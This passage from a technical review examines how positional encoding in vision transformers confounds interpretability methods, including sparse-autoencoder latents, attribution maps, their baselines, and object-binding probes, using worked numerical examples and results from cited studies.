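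These latents fire on 14–31% of tokens, while the median latent in the dictionary fires on fewer than 0.5%. Two full rows make up 14% of the patches, so these rates are about what one would expect if each latent fired on a fixed band of patches in every image.

To check that the bands did not depend on image content, the researchers displayed one row latent and one column latent from each model on photographs of cockatoos, a golf cart and a volcano. Each latent activated in the same band in all three. The bands also stayed in place when the researchers shuffled the patches of an image. Two of the eight latents had less clear patterns. SAM's row latent had a second band elsewhere in the grid, and DINO's column latent was weak and diffuse.

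Language models show a similar pattern. GPT-2 small also adds a learned position vector to each token embedding, and an SAE trained on the vectors entering its first layer has about 50 positional latents out of 24,576. These cover 128 text positions, so most respond to a range of neighbouring positions, much as the vision latents respond to bands. Neighbouring position vectors are very similar, so a separate latent for each position would produce near-duplicates that are of little use in a sparse dictionary.

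At that point in GPT-2, each vector is exactly the sum of a word-piece embedding and a position embedding, so researchers can pair every word piece with every position and average over the whole vocabulary. If a latent still prefers certain positions after this averaging, the words that usually occur there cannot be the cause. The same method does not work for images, because there is no complete list of possible patches to average over. The closest equivalent is to shuffle real patches.

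The latents at block 2 form narrow bands, while DINOv2 has three broad latents. This fits the loss of exact position with depth, since an SAE needs many latents to reconstruct a detailed position code but only a few to reconstruct a flat sheet. But the SAEs also differ in dictionary size, number of active latents and the model they were trained on, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of depth.

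### What is left after zeroing the positional latents

If these latents hold the model's information about position, setting them to zero should prevent a probe from reading position. Mannes and colleagues tested this in the supervised model by zeroing the latents in order of selectivity. Each time, they rebuilt the patch vectors from the remaining latents and trained a new linear probe to identify a patch's exact position. They shuffled the patch contents throughout, as in the RPI test.

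| Latents set to zero | Probe accuracy (%) |
|---|---|
| None (SAE reconstruction) | 99.7 |
| 4 positional | 95.9 |
| 8 positional | 60.5 |
| 12 positional | 44.0 |
| 16 positional | 33.2 |
| All 20 positional | 22.9 |
| 20 random | 99.1 |

Removing 20 random latents is a weak control because most latents fire so rarely that removing them changes little, whatever they represent. A second control therefore used five random sets that matched the positional latents in firing rate and strength. Zeroing these sets left the probe's accuracy at or near its level on the plain reconstruction in all four models.

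The spatial similarity–distance correlation (SSDC) fell later than the probe's accuracy, and most of its drop came when the last few latents were zeroed. Losing a few bands makes some positions hard to tell apart, but the remaining bands keep nearby patches more alike than distant ones until almost all are gone. With the full set zeroed, the SSDC fell to 0.23 or below in every model.

The row and column latents also work separately. In the supervised model, R² for predicting a patch's row by regression fell from 0.99 to 0.52 when only the row latents were zeroed. R² for the column fell from 0.99 to 0.71 when only the column latents were zeroed. In all four models, R² for the other axis stayed at 0.92 or above.

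These results might suggest that a researcher can delete about 20 latents and continue with patch vectors that are free of position. That would be a mistake, because every SAE leaves something out. A patch vector equals its reconstruction plus an error term:

x = x̂ + e.

For these four SAEs, the error e accounts for 11–14% of the variation in the vectors. A researcher who zeroes some latents and passes on only the new reconstruction also removes this error. To change only the chosen latents, the researcher can compute e before the edit and add it back afterwards. Stevens, Chao and colleagues (2025) do this whenever they edit latents in a vision transformer in *Sparse Autoencoders for Scientifically Rigorous Interpretation of Vision Models*.

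When Mannes and colleagues added the error back, much of the positional information returned. The table gives the exact-place probe's accuracy, in per cent, at block 2. The figures come from a second set of runs on 1,000 images per model, so the supervised model with its positional latents zeroed scores 16.6% here, compared with 22.9% in the larger run above.

| What the vectors contain | Supervised | DINO | AugReg | SAM |
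|---|---|---|---|---|
| All latents and the error (intact model) | 100.0 | 99.9 | 100.0 | 100.0 |
| All latents, no error | 100.0 | 96.8 | 99.9 | 100.0 |
| Positional latents zeroed, error kept | 67.2 | 84.4 | 93.2 | 57.0 |
| Positional latents zeroed, no error | 16.6 | 5.9 | 28.4 | 8.8 |

Removing only the reconstruction error barely lowers the probe's accuracy, so the latents are enough to identify a patch's position. When the positional latents are removed and the error is kept, the probe still finds the exact position of 57–93% of patches, compared with 0.5% by chance. Both the positional latents and the error contain position information, and accuracy collapses only when both are removed. In AugReg, deleting every latent that the screen flagged lowers the probe's accuracy by less than seven percentage points.

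The grid-like layout did not return with the error. SSDC stayed between 0.07 and 0.25, compared with 0.47 to 0.76 in the intact models. The positions can still be told apart, however, so a probe trained to find sky could still learn which positions usually show it.

Swapping activations gives further evidence that the positional latents depend on a patch's place in the image and very little on what the image shows. Replacing a patch's positional activations with those from the same place in another image hardly changed SSDC or the probe's accuracy. Replacing them with activations from a different place in the same image lowered SSDC to 0.14 or below. This swap also lowered classification accuracy, so the model makes some use of these latents.

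### Why the screen finds little in RoPE models

The same screen found no row or column bands in models with rotary positional encoding (RoPE). Mannes and colleagues applied the screen at five depths of a RoPE ViT-B trained on image labels, and no latent had a selectivity above 3.4. In a DINOv3 ViT-B at block 4, the highest selectivity was 1.8.

In these models, attention builds up positional information over several blocks, mostly from the edges inward, and the resulting signal may change too gradually across the grid for the screen to detect. For example, if a latent's activation rises steadily from zero in the leftmost column to a maximum in the rightmost, its peak column activation is only twice the average. Its selectivity is therefore 2, even though its activation depends only on position. A latent that is equally active across half the grid and inactive elsewhere also scores 2. DINOv2's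 "left" and "right" latents would probably score low on this screen too.

A low score therefore rules out narrow bands but not broad positional latents. Broad latents would fit DINOv3 at block 4, where the vectors encode a patch's approximate position better than its exact one. A screen based on rank correlation would be better at finding latents that change gradually with position. Sun and colleagues used such a screen for text. They measured how strongly each token's vector points along a latent's direction and correlated this with the token's distance from the last full stop, the last line break or the start of the text. They counted a latent as positional if the correlation was above 0.4 or below −0.4.

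Even with a better screen, the SAE would be a poor tool for experiments on these models. Passing the RoPE ViT-B's vectors through the SAE and back raised SSDC by up to 0.214 with no latent edited, compared with shifts of 0.062 and 0.065 in two APE models. The effect of zeroing a latent in the RoPE model is therefore hard to separate from the effect of reconstruction.

In DINOv3, zeroing the 22 most selective latents lowered SSDC by only 9%, from 0.948 to 0.863. Mannes and colleagues had decided in advance that a useful edit should lower it by at least 30%. They turned to the rotations instead, because switching off a rotation removes its effect exactly and needs no reconstruction.

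### Do published SAE collections check for position?

Several groups have released SAEs for vision transformers so that others can search their latents for visual concepts. *Into the Rabbit Hull*, the DINOv2 study by Fel and colleagues, reports a spatial footprint for every latent. *Interpreting vision transformers via residual replacement model* (2025) analysed 6,600 SAE latents from all layers of a vision transformer and also reports types specialised for spatial position. Other collections describe their latents in ways that would not show whether one is positional.

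*Sparse autoencoders reveal selective remapping of visual concepts during adaptation* (Lim, Choi and colleagues, 2024) trains an SAE with 49,152 latents on CLIP. It summarises each latent by how many images activate it, how strongly they do so, and how varied their class labels are. None of these measures shows where in the grid the latent fires. A latent for the left edge would activate in nearly every image and favour no class. The researchers interpret a very frequent latent as either a common concept or noise, and they found that latents with varied labels often represent a shared visual style. A positional latent could therefore be mistaken for a common concept, noise or a visual style.

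Their example images would not help much either, because they are the images in which a latent is most active on average across all patches. A purely positional latent has about the same average activation in every image, so small and perhaps accidental differences would determine which images appear.

Before training, Stevens and colleagues subtract the mean activation vector, which removes μ but leaves the positional term a(p) for the SAE to learn. They then interpret latents of CLIP and DINOv2 from the images and patches that activate them most. If a latent responded to the bottom of the image, its top patches would come from the bottom of photographs, and many would show grass, floors or roads, so a reader could reasonably name it "ground".

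Two other SAE collections come with measurements across the patch grid, but these cover the whole dictionary instead of single latents. Joseph, Suresh and colleagues (2025), in *Steering CLIP's vision transformer with sparse autoencoders*, counted the active latents at each patch position and found more at the centre than at the edges in every layer. *CLIP-Scope?*, a release of eight SAEs with 65,536 latents each, reports that outer patches are easier to reconstruct than central ones. Both attribute the pattern to richer information in the middle of the image, and *CLIP-Scope?* mentions foreground objects. That is plausible, but a positional signal could also make the centre differ from the edges. Repeating the count on images with shuffled patches would show how much of the difference remains when the subject is no longer in the middle.

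Some methods are less prone to this problem than inspecting a gallery of patches. To find latents for water backgrounds, Joseph and colleagues compared each latent's average activation on images with and without water. A purely positional latent has the same average in both sets, so the comparison filters it out. A latent that depends on both position and content, such as one for blue patches near the bottom, can still be selected.

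The lack of a check probably matters more for DINOv2 than for the last layers of CLIP, whose patch vectors contain much less information about position. It could matter in CLIP's early layers, which Joseph and colleagues also cover, because CLIP adds a position vector at the start like other APE models. For text, Gao and colleagues include a simple test when they automatically generate explanations of latents: they insert a padding token at the start of a passage and see whether the latent responds differently to the same words. Shifting the crop of a photograph by one patch would be a similar test for images.

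### "Top row" or "sky"?

A footprint shows where a latent tends to fire, but not why. Imagine two latents in DINOv2's 16 × 16 grid. The first has an activation of 1 on every patch in the top row of every image, whatever the patch shows. The second responds only to sky, with an activation of 2.5. If sky fills exactly the top row in 40% of the images and is absent from the rest, the second latent's average in the top row is also 0.4 × 2.5 = 1.

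Both latents have a footprint of 1 in the top row and 0 elsewhere, an entropy of 4 bits, and a row selectivity of 16, the maximum for this grid. They differ only in images whose top row shows something other than sky, and averaging over all images hides that difference.

Fel and colleagues write that their position-specific latents may come from leftover positional encoding, biases in the training images or simple geometric patterns. A "bottom-only" latent could come from any of these.

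Firing rates help distinguish position from content. The imaginary "top row" latent fires in every image, while the "sky" latent fires in only 40% of them. A latent that fires at the same places in almost every image is unlikely to represent something that only some of the images contain, which favours a positional reading of DINOv2's three dense latents. Firing rates are less informative about a latent that fires in only some images, because it might respond to sky anywhere or only to bright patches in the top row. To tell these apart, a researcher has to compare patches with and without sky at the same place in the grid.

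## How does position distort saliency and attribution maps?

Researchers usually lay an attribution map over the photograph, and readers take a bright patch to mean that the model used what the patch shows. Position can make that reading wrong in four ways. The method may assign a patch relevance that came from its position in the grid. It may compare the patch with a blank image that still contains positional information. The map may look accurate only because photographers centre their subjects. And a map of where a latent fires may highlight patches that did not contribute to its firing.

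### Splitting relevance between content and position

Layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP) starts from a model's output, such as the score for "dog", and passes it backwards through the network. At each layer it divides a unit's share of the score, called its relevance, among the inputs that produced the unit's value. The relevance in every layer should add up to the original score, a property called conservation.

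In a model with an APE, the backward pass eventually reaches the sum of content and position that enters the first block. The LRP rule for addition divides relevance in proportion to the two terms. If one coordinate has content c and position e, and relevance R arrives at their sum, then

R_position = e · R / (c + e + ε) and R_content = c · R / (c + e + ε),

where ε is a tiny number that prevents division by zero. Suppose the position value is 3, the content value is 1 and the relevance is 8. The sum is 4, so position receives 3/4 of the relevance, which is 6, and content receives 2. When the terms have opposite signs, one share can exceed the total. With position 3 and content −1, the sum is 2, so position receives 12 and content −4.

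Bakish, Zimerman and colleagues (2025) pointed out in *Revisiting LRP* that earlier LRP methods for transformers kept only the content share. In the first example, a map made this way would contain only 2 of the 8 units. *Revisiting LRP* measured the positional share in three sizes of DeiT, a vision transformer trained on ImageNet labels. It was 16.75% of all relevance in the tiny model, 22.39% in the small one and 9.22% in the base one.

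Their method, PA-LRP, keeps both shares. It drops the negative values and adds up the rest for each patch. For RoPE models, it treats the rotation in each block as another input and assigns it relevance from the rotated queries and keys.

Conservation is a weaker argument for this method than it first appears, because it fixes the total relevance but not how much of it belongs to position. Dropping negative values also breaks the sum. In the second example, the finished map would show 12 units where only 8 arrived. The proof for RoPE also assumes that the rest of the procedure conserves relevance. PA-LRP builds on AttnLRP, a leading LRP method for transformers, and *HiLRP* (Nishankar, Sanjeewani and colleagues, 2026) found that AttnLRP's treatment of softmax retained only 29% of the relevance. An alternative that treats the attention weights as fixed retained 82%, but it sends relevance only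 through the value vectors, which RoPE does not rotate, so the rotations would receive none.

Even the split at the first block depends on how the model is parameterized. Most implementations add a trained constant vector to every patch during embedding. Subtracting 2 from one coordinate of every position vector and adding 2 to the same coordinate of that constant leaves the model's output unchanged for every image. But the position value in the first example is now 1 and the content value 3, so position receives 2 units of relevance instead of 6. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) raised a similar objection using two digit-recognition networks that computed the same outputs from inputs differing by a constant. Several methods, including a form of LRP, produced different heatmaps for the two networks.

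The 22.39% figure therefore depends partly on an arbitrary choice. Subtracting the average position vector from each position vector and adding it to the content would remove that choice. Only differences between positions would then count as positional, as in the definition of the positional component a(p).

### Do maps improve when position gets a share?

Bakish and colleagues compared PA-LRP with AttnLRP in two kinds of test. In the segmentation test, they split each map into foreground and background and compared the result with a labelled outline of the object. Their main score, mean intersection over union (mIoU), divides the area two regions share by the area they cover together. In the perturbation tests, they masked between 10% and 90% of the image in order of relevance and tracked the model's accuracy. If a map is good, accuracy should stay high when the least relevant parts are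 masked first and drop sharply when the most relevant parts are masked first.

| Test on DeiT (AttnLRP → PA-LRP) | Base | Small | Tiny |
|---|---|---|---|
| Segmentation mIoU, higher is better | 50.1 → 51.4 | 50.0 → 51.7 | 52.9 → 55.9 |
| Least relevant first, predicted class, higher is better | 52.2 → 55.0 | 50.7 → 53.5 | 43.8 → 50.1 |
| Most relevant first, predicted class, lower is better | 10.8 → 9.9 | 10.5 → 9.1 | 2.8 → 3.6 |
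| Most relevant first, target class, lower is better | 8.0 → 9.2 | 9.8 → 8.5 | 2.5 → 3.2 |

PA-LRP's maps overlapped better with objects in all three models, and they were better at identifying parts the model didn't need. When the most relevant parts were removed first, PA-LRP did better in three of the six comparisons and worse in the other three. These results are consistent with maps that cover more of the object but are no better at finding the patches that matter most.

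The researchers see positional relevance as a signal that earlier methods lost. Maps made from positional relevance alone covered whole animals, such as a snake and a shark, while AttnLRP picked out scattered patches. The researchers suggest that positional relevance captures structure and broad regions, and they expect it to be larger for objects that usually appear in a particular setting, such as boats on water.

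The shape of these maps may have a simpler explanation. The addition rule only divides relevance that has already reached a patch. If the later layers send most of it to the patches that show a snake, the positional share will be snake-shaped too, whatever the position vectors contain. The positional share may look less fragmented because neighbouring position vectors are similar, while the contents of neighbouring patches can differ sharply.

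Bakish and colleagues also built a tiny attention layer that gives the content of its two tokens zero weight, so the output depends only on their order. Earlier LRP rules give both tokens zero relevance, which leaves the output unexplained. But a heatmap that highlighted one of them would be correct about the role of its position and misleading about its content, since replacing the tokens with any others would not change the output. Showing the relevance of position and content in separate maps would avoid this confusion. PA-LRP adds the two together, which hides the distinction.

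On the opposing view, positional relevance contaminates the map with a location prior, a general preference for places where objects usually lie. This preference could raise the map's overlap with objects without reflecting anything in the particular image. The comparisons with AttnLRP cannot rule this out, because they do not measure how well a map that ignored the image would do.

### How well does a map score if it ignores the image?

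*Corner Cases* (2025) reports that the main object is in the middle of the frame in most ImageNet photographs. *HiLRP* therefore used a soft bright spot in the centre, the same for every image, as a control map. On ImageNet photographs, the spot scored higher than all the real attribution methods on intersection over union and on average precision, another measure of overlap. *HiLRP* scored the maps against boxes around the objects, so the spot's advantage might be smaller on exact outlines like those in the DeiT test. The paper recommends reporting such a control beside every localisation score.

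The spot also did nearly as well as possible in the Pointing Game, a popular test that counts a hit when the brightest pixel of a map falls on the object. Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explainability Transfer?*, ran this test with 13 attribution methods, eight networks and 1,000 ImageNet photographs. They judged hits using boxes that covered 59% of the image on average, so a random point scored 0.61.

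Grad-CAM, which combines the channels of a late feature map according to their gradients, scored a perfect 1.00 in the Pointing Game on three of the networks and 0.93 on ViT-B/16. A stricter measure, the share of each map's total brightness that lay inside the object's exact outline, gave 0.51, 0.60 and 0.55 for those three networks and 0.56 for ViT-B/16.

On average, a uniform saliency map would put 0.18 of its brightness on the object, because the objects fill 18% of the image. A map concentrated at the centre would score higher on this measure, even if it were the same for every image. For example, if an object covers 18% of a photograph and lies entirely within a central region that covers half of it, a map spread evenly over that region puts 0.18 / 0.50 = 0.36 of its brightness on the object. On ViT-B/16, SmoothGrad, which averages gradients over noisy copies of the image, scored 0.40,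 more than twice the uniform map's score but only a little above that of the hypothetical centre map.

A stable attribution method can also reflect a location prior, since a map that always highlighted the same central spot would be perfectly stable. Attention rollout, which multiplies attention weights across layers, was by far the most stable method on ViT-B/16 under small input changes. But its maps were nearly flat, and it scored 0.64 in the Pointing Game, close to the level of a random point.

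Harder images make the test more informative. *Explaining Classifiers using Adversarial Perturbations on the Perceptual Ball* (2019) includes a baseline that always points at the centre of the image. On the VOC photographs, this baseline scored 69.6%, against 86.6% for Grad-CAM on a convolutional network. On a subset where the object fills less than a quarter of the image and another class is also present, the baseline fell to 42.4% and Grad-CAM to 74.0%, so Grad-CAM's lead grew from 17 points to almost 32.

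Researchers can also break the link between objects and the centre by building new images. In the grid version of the Pointing Game, which *Greedy PIG* (2023) describes, they stitch together photographs of different classes and ask for an explanation of one class. *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations* (2023) scores a map by the share of its positive attribution that falls in the correct cell. With four cells, a map that highlights only a central spot scores 25% whichever class the researcher chooses. However, classifiers rarely train on such collages, so they may behave differently on them than on ordinary photographs.

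### Comparing a map with the average map

A more direct way to find a location prior is to average the maps of many images and see what they share. *Common Objects Out of Context (COOCo)* (2025), a study of how vision-language models refer to objects in scenes, did this with attention maps after finding that the model attended to the same tokens in many images. For each layer, the study averaged the attention maps over the dataset, subtracted the average from each image's map, and kept only the positive differences.

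Subtracting the average attention map can remove too much. Suppose a central patch receives 0.025 of the attention in one image and 0.020 on average, while a corner patch receives 0.008 in that image and 0.002 on average. Subtraction leaves 0.005 for the centre and 0.006 for the corner, so the corner looks more important even though it received less than a third as much attention. If most images in the dataset have their subject in the middle, the average map also contains the model's correct responses to those subjects, and subtracting it removes part of those responses.

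Eye-movement research has dealt with this problem for longer. In that field, a "saliency map" predicts where people will look, and people tend to look near the centre of an image. A common score, the area under the curve (AUC), measures how well a map separates the points people looked at from other points. *What do different evaluation metrics tell us about saliency models?* (2016) explains that a map of the centre alone gets a high AUC if the other points come from anywhere in the image. The "shuffled" AUC takes the other points from places where people looked in other images. Those points are also mostly central, so the centre map's score falls to 0.5, the level of chance.

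The shuffled score also penalises a good map for including the centre. *Revisiting Saliency Metrics* (2020) warns that the score may favour "anti-center" maps, which are biased towards the edges.

One way to check attribution maps without altering them is to score each map against the object outline from a different image. PA-LRP raised mIoU by 1.3 points on the base DeiT. If it raised the score about as much with mismatched outlines, the gain would come from favoring certain locations across images. If the gain disappeared with mismatched outlines, it would depend on the particular image, and the view of Bakish and colleagues would have much stronger support.

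A map that favours certain positions can accurately reflect how the model works. In SVHN, a dataset of photographed house numbers, the task is to name only the digit in the centre. A model needs position to know which digit to name, so a map centred on that digit may be entirely faithful. *Learning to Adapt to Position Bias in Vision Transformer Classifiers* (2025) uses SVHN as an extreme case and shows that datasets differ in how much position helps a classifier. Even when position does contribute to an output, a reader can mistake its contribution for evidence about what a patch shows.

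### What a blank image leaves in place

Many attribution methods compare the image with a baseline that is supposed to contain nothing. Integrated gradients moves in a straight line from the baseline x′ to the image x and adds up the gradients of the output F along the way:

IGᵢ = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) ∫₀¹ ∂F(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα.

Here i is one input value, and α runs from 0 at the baseline to 1 at the image. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (2017) proposed a black image as the baseline for object recognition because it contains no objects and looks to people like an absence of signal. But in a vision transformer with an APE, the 196 patches of a black image still receive 196 different position vectors.

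In a toy model, the output is content times position, F = c × e, and a patch has c = 1 and e = 3. A black baseline sets c to 0 but leaves e at 3. The gradient with respect to c is then 3 all along the path from baseline to input, so the content receives an attribution of 3. The same content at a position where e = 1 would receive only 1. If the baseline for the first patch also set e to 0, c and e would grow together along the path, and content and position would each receive 1.5.

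In a model that adds content and position, F = c + e, the black baseline gives the content an attribution of 1 in either place. The contribution of position is already in the baseline's own output, so it never appears in the map. The map therefore measures how the output changes when these contents replace black at the same places, but it does not use a reference without position.

*Real Images, Worse Judgments* (2026) still uses a black image as the visual baseline when applying integrated gradients to a vision-language model. Yang and colleagues found that DINOv2's output varied across the grid even when the input was all zeros, so such a baseline may not be neutral.

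Masking tests can also leave position information intact. *What Helps---and What Hurts* (2026) evaluates maps for a ViT by setting its 196 patches to zero one at a time, from most to least important and then in reverse. If the zeros replace pixels, the model still receives a position vector for every patch, even after all the content is gone.

The choice of baseline affects such tests. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) compared nine baselines on a ViT, using 6,000 explanations. In the Deletion test, which removes important parts first, the ranking of attribution methods depended so much on the baseline that the researchers called it unreliable. The Insertion test, which adds important parts first, was somewhat more stable, though more sensitive to the baseline than on a convolutional network. The researchers think the model's architecture and training images are the likely reason, but the results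 don't show that position in particular is responsible.

Vision transformers accept any number of tokens, so a region can instead be removed by dropping its tokens from the input. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) does this, mainly because blacked-out pixels can push a model towards particular wrong answers. *Token-Based Detection of Spurious Correlations in Vision Transformers* (2025) shows examples of partly masked photographs that a convolutional network misclassified but ViTs classified correctly with the masked tokens dropped.

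Dropping a token removes its content and its position together, so the test measures their joint effect. Each way of removing a patch suits a different question:

| What replaces the patch | Content | Position | What the change in output reflects |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black pixels | Black | Kept | This content compared with black at the same place |
| A zero vector after position is added | Removed | Removed | Both together, with an input the model never met in training |
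| Nothing (the token is dropped) | Removed | Removed | Both together, with fewer tokens |
| A patch from the same place in another image | Replaced | Kept | This content compared with other real content at that place |

The last option resembles position-matched comparison, which compares the vectors of patches at the same position. Keeping position information in the vectors is an advantage there, because it is the same on both sides.

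### Where a latent fires and what makes it fire

Researchers often draw a heatmap of an SAE latent by colouring each patch according to the latent's activation. The map shows where the latent fires, but the cause may be elsewhere in the image, because by the later layers attention has moved information between patches many times. People readily treat the heatmap as an attribution map anyway and assume that the latent responds to whatever the bright patches show.

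Fel and colleagues found that, for many ImageNet classes, the few DINOv2 latents that matter most for classification include what they call an "Elsewhere" latent. In a photograph of a rabbit, this latent fires across much of the image but not on the rabbit. It stops firing when the rabbit is removed, so it does not simply detect grass or background, even though a heatmap would suggest that the model recognises rabbits by their surroundings.

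To find out what makes these latents fire, the researchers used RISE, a method that hides random parts of the image and records the effect. For a latent with activation z, the importance of patch i is

Γ(i) = E[z(x ⊙ m) | mᵢ = 1],

where m is a random mask and x ⊙ m is the image with the masked parts removed. In words, it is the average activation over all the masks that leave patch i visible. If the latent averages 0.9 when the rabbit's head is visible and 0.4 when a certain patch of grass is visible, the head is more important. Each explanation took 8,000 forward passes. The object consistently came out as the most important region, though the latent fired everywhere else.

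Position vectors stay in place when RISE hides pixels, so differences in the model's output between masks come from the content they reveal. This makes RISE a good complement to the activation map. Fel and colleagues suggest that "Elsewhere" latents are useful because the classifier they studied averages the patch vectors. Evidence for a rabbit therefore counts as much on a patch of grass as on the rabbit itself, and it may remain when something covers part of the animal.

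These latents could also be mistaken for positional ones. If most photographs have their subject in the middle, an "Elsewhere" latent will fire mainly in a ring around the border. A latent that responds to the edge of the grid could produce the same pattern. Removing the object would distinguish them, because only the edge latent would keep firing.

In *Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision*, Han, Kim and Kwak (2025) studied more broadly how the patches where a latent activates can differ from the patches that cause the activation. They trained an SAE on each layer of a large CLIP model and used an attribution method to trace a latent's activation back to the image patches responsible. One latent, which they labelled "Despair", fired most strongly on a patch of bare floor, but the attribution map highlighted spilled pills elsewhere in the picture. The latent fired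 only when the pills appeared together with a frowning face.

The researchers tested these maps by inserting patches into a blank image in order of importance. Patches chosen by attribution restored a latent's activation better than patches chosen by where the latent fired. AttnLRP worked best of the four attribution methods they tried. The improvement was modest for latents that fire on the thing they represent, and the method matters most for those that don't.

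They also inspected the first 100 latents in every layer and counted those whose strongest activations lay away from their apparent cause. Such latents were rare before layer 9, and all of them fired only on the class token. Their share peaked at about 14% in layer 22. This figure is rough because it rests on human judgement and a small sample from one model, but it suggests that activation maps locate causes more reliably in early layers than in late ones.

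Attribution does not fully remove the problem of position. AttnLRP leaves out the positional share of relevance, and a blank image still has position vectors. The insertion test can therefore help identify position-selective latents, because such a latent should already fire on the blank image and inserting patches should change its activation very little. An attribution map for such a latent would still have a brightest patch, and a reader might look there for a visual concept that does not exist.

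How much a latent affects the model's output must also be measured separately from what makes it fire. In *From What to How*, Dreyer, Hufe and colleagues (2025) estimate this effect in CLIP by multiplying a latent's activation by the gradient of the output with respect to it. The product approximates how much the output would fall if the latent were switched off. They also compare a latent's effect in one image with its mean effect over a reference set, and flag values more than three standard deviations above that mean.

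They worked with the class token, but comparing effects against a reference set would be useful for patch latents too. In a classifier that averages patch vectors, a purely positional latent has the same average activation in every image, so it adds the same amount to the "rabbit" score every time. Its estimated effect could be large in each photograph, but it would not help separate photographs of rabbits from the rest. The comparison would reveal this, because the latent's effect in any one image would be the same as in the reference set.

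## How does position inflate the results of probes, clusterings and feature maps?

A probe learns to predict a label from a patch vector, using any information in the vector that helps. In ordinary photographs, labels such as "sky", "ground" and depth vary with height in the image, so a probe for one of them can score well by reading the patch's coordinates from its vector.

The split of a patch vector into parts shows how. A linear probe multiplies the vector by weights w and adds a constant b, so its score is

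w·x(n,p) + b = (w·μ + b) + w·a(p) + w·s(n) + w·r(n,p).

The term w·a(p) has the same value at position p in every image. If sky usually fills the top rows of the training images, training makes this term high there, which biases the probe towards "sky" for any patch in those rows, including a patch of ceiling.

The amount of detail in this fixed map depends on the layer. In the early blocks of a model with an APE, the position vectors span many dimensions, so a linear probe with suitable weights can produce almost any map from them. In DINOv2's last layers, the position vectors lie close to a plane, so a linear probe can produce little more than a steady slope across the image. A slope from top to bottom still helps predict sky, ground or depth, but it helps much less with the main object, which is usually in the centre.

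Partial knowledge of coordinates can be enough to judge a spatial relation fairly accurately. For example, a probe might be tested on whether the first of two patches is above the second, when the two are in different rows of a 14-row grid. A rule that uses only the first patch's row, and answers "yes" if it is in the top half, is right for 140 of the 182 possible ordered pairs of rows, or 77%. A rule that uses both rows is always right. High accuracy on "above" therefore shows that the vectors contain positions, which is a weaker finding than showing that they represent the relation between two objects.

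The obvious baseline for a probe is a predictor that receives only patch coordinates. For a single patch, it can look up the average label at that position in the training images. The probe's gain should be measured relative to this baseline's score.

### Are two patches on the same object?

Patches on the same object tend to be close together, so distance alone predicts whether two patches share an object. Suppose a row of eight patches shows two objects, each four patches wide. The row contains 28 pairs of patches.

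| Distance between the patches | Pairs | Pairs on the same object | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7 | 6 | 86% |
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 67% |
| 3 | 5 | 2 | 40% |
| 4 to 7 | 10 | 0 | 0% |

Always answering "different" is right for 16 of the 28 pairs, or 57%. Answering "same" when the distance is 1 or 2, and "different" otherwise, is right for 23, or 82%, without using what the patches show. A probe that scored 90% would be 33 points better than the constant answer but only 8 points better than the distance rule.

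In *Does Object Binding Naturally Emerge in Large Pretrained Vision Transformers?* (2025), Li, Salehi and colleagues trained probes of this kind on ADE20K, a dataset of scenes with labelled objects. Their best probe computes xᵀWy + b from the vectors x and y of two patches and converts the result to a probability. On DINOv2-Large, it was right for 90.2% of pairs. Always answering "different" scored 72.6%, and a rule with a single distance threshold scored 77.16%.

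Li and colleagues do not make it entirely clear what kind of distance this rule uses. They say that the baseline captures statistics of the dataset, which suggests distance on the grid, but they call it "patch embedding distance", which could mean distance between vectors. Grid distance seems more likely, since they test vector similarity separately. If so, the rule predicts from position alone, and this changes how to interpret the weaker models' results. The last column below shows each model's best accuracy minus the rule's score.

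| Model | Best probe accuracy (%) | Gain over always "different" (points) | Gain over the distance rule (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2-Large | 90.2 | 17.6 | 13.0 |
| DINOv2-Giant | 88.8 | 16.2 | 11.6 |
| DINOv2-Base | 87.5 | 14.9 | 10.3 |
| DINOv2-Small | 86.7 | 14.1 | 9.5 |
| ViT-L trained on image labels | 84.2 | 11.6 | 7.0 |
| CLIP ViT-L | 82.9 | 10.3 | 5.7 |
| MAE ViT-L (trained to fill in hidden patches) | 76.3 | 3.7 | −0.9 |

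The probe on MAE does slightly worse than the distance rule, so its small gain over the constant answer is no evidence that MAE represents objects. CLIP's gain falls by almost half when measured against the distance rule instead of the constant answer. The distance rule is also crude, since it uses only a single threshold. A predictor given the coordinates of both patches could learn, for example, that two patches near the top often both belong to the sky, and the probes would probably beat it by less.

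Position could also explain which form of probe did best. Li and colleagues found that probes that multiply the two patch vectors did much better than a probe that adds a score for one patch to a score for the other. They took this as evidence that the model encodes "same object" as a relation between pairs. But closeness is also a relation between pairs, and a sum of scores cannot express it. If two patches at the left edge have scores high enough to count as close, and so do two patches at the right edge, then at least one pair with a patch from each edge will count as close too. A product can express closeness because xᵀWy contains the term a(p)ᵀWa(q), which can be large for neighbouring places and small for distant ones.

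Some of the examples are harder to explain by distance. In a picture of overlapping deer, the probe separated the animals and linked disconnected parts of the same deer.

A model may also legitimately use position to keep objects apart. Li and colleagues made an image with two identical red cars, which a ViT can distinguish only by position. In the middle layers of DINOv2-Large, the probe distinguished the cars. In later layers, it increasingly classified them as one object, and patch coordinates became harder to read at about the same depth. Li and colleagues suggest that the network uses location to separate objects that look alike, then discards it. If they are right, subtracting the distance rule's score also subtracts some real object binding, the grouping of parts into objects.

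Li and colleagues also tested whether the signal matters by shuffling the part of each vector that the probe uses among an image's patches. The score for segmenting individual objects fell from 35.1% to 28.2%. But that part can include position as well as object identity, and the shuffle scrambles both.

### The probe's score at different distances

Singal (2026), in *Emergent Object Binding Has a Finite Spatial Horizon*, took the same kind of probe and measured how its output changes with distance. For pairs on the same object in an early layer of DINOv3-Large, the average probability of "same object" was 0.74 when the patches were less than 3 apart. At 15 to 22 patches apart, it was between 0.52 and 0.58. The decline followed the formula

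P(same | d) = a·e^(−d/λ) + c,

where d is the distance, λ sets how quickly the probability falls, and c is the level at which it settles. On COCO, a dataset of everyday photographs, λ was about 5.5 patches and c about 0.43.

Singal expects the decline and relies more on the floor c, reasoning that if distant patches of one object still score fairly high, closeness can't be the only reason. But these averages cover only pairs that are on the same object. A predictor that used only distance would also start high, fall and level off, and its curve would be the same for objects of every size. The measured curves for different sizes are indeed close together. The training data had equal numbers of same-object and different-object pairs, so a probe with no information would output 0.5, and the floor on COCO is below that. Interpreting the floor requires the scores for different-object pairs at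 the same distances.

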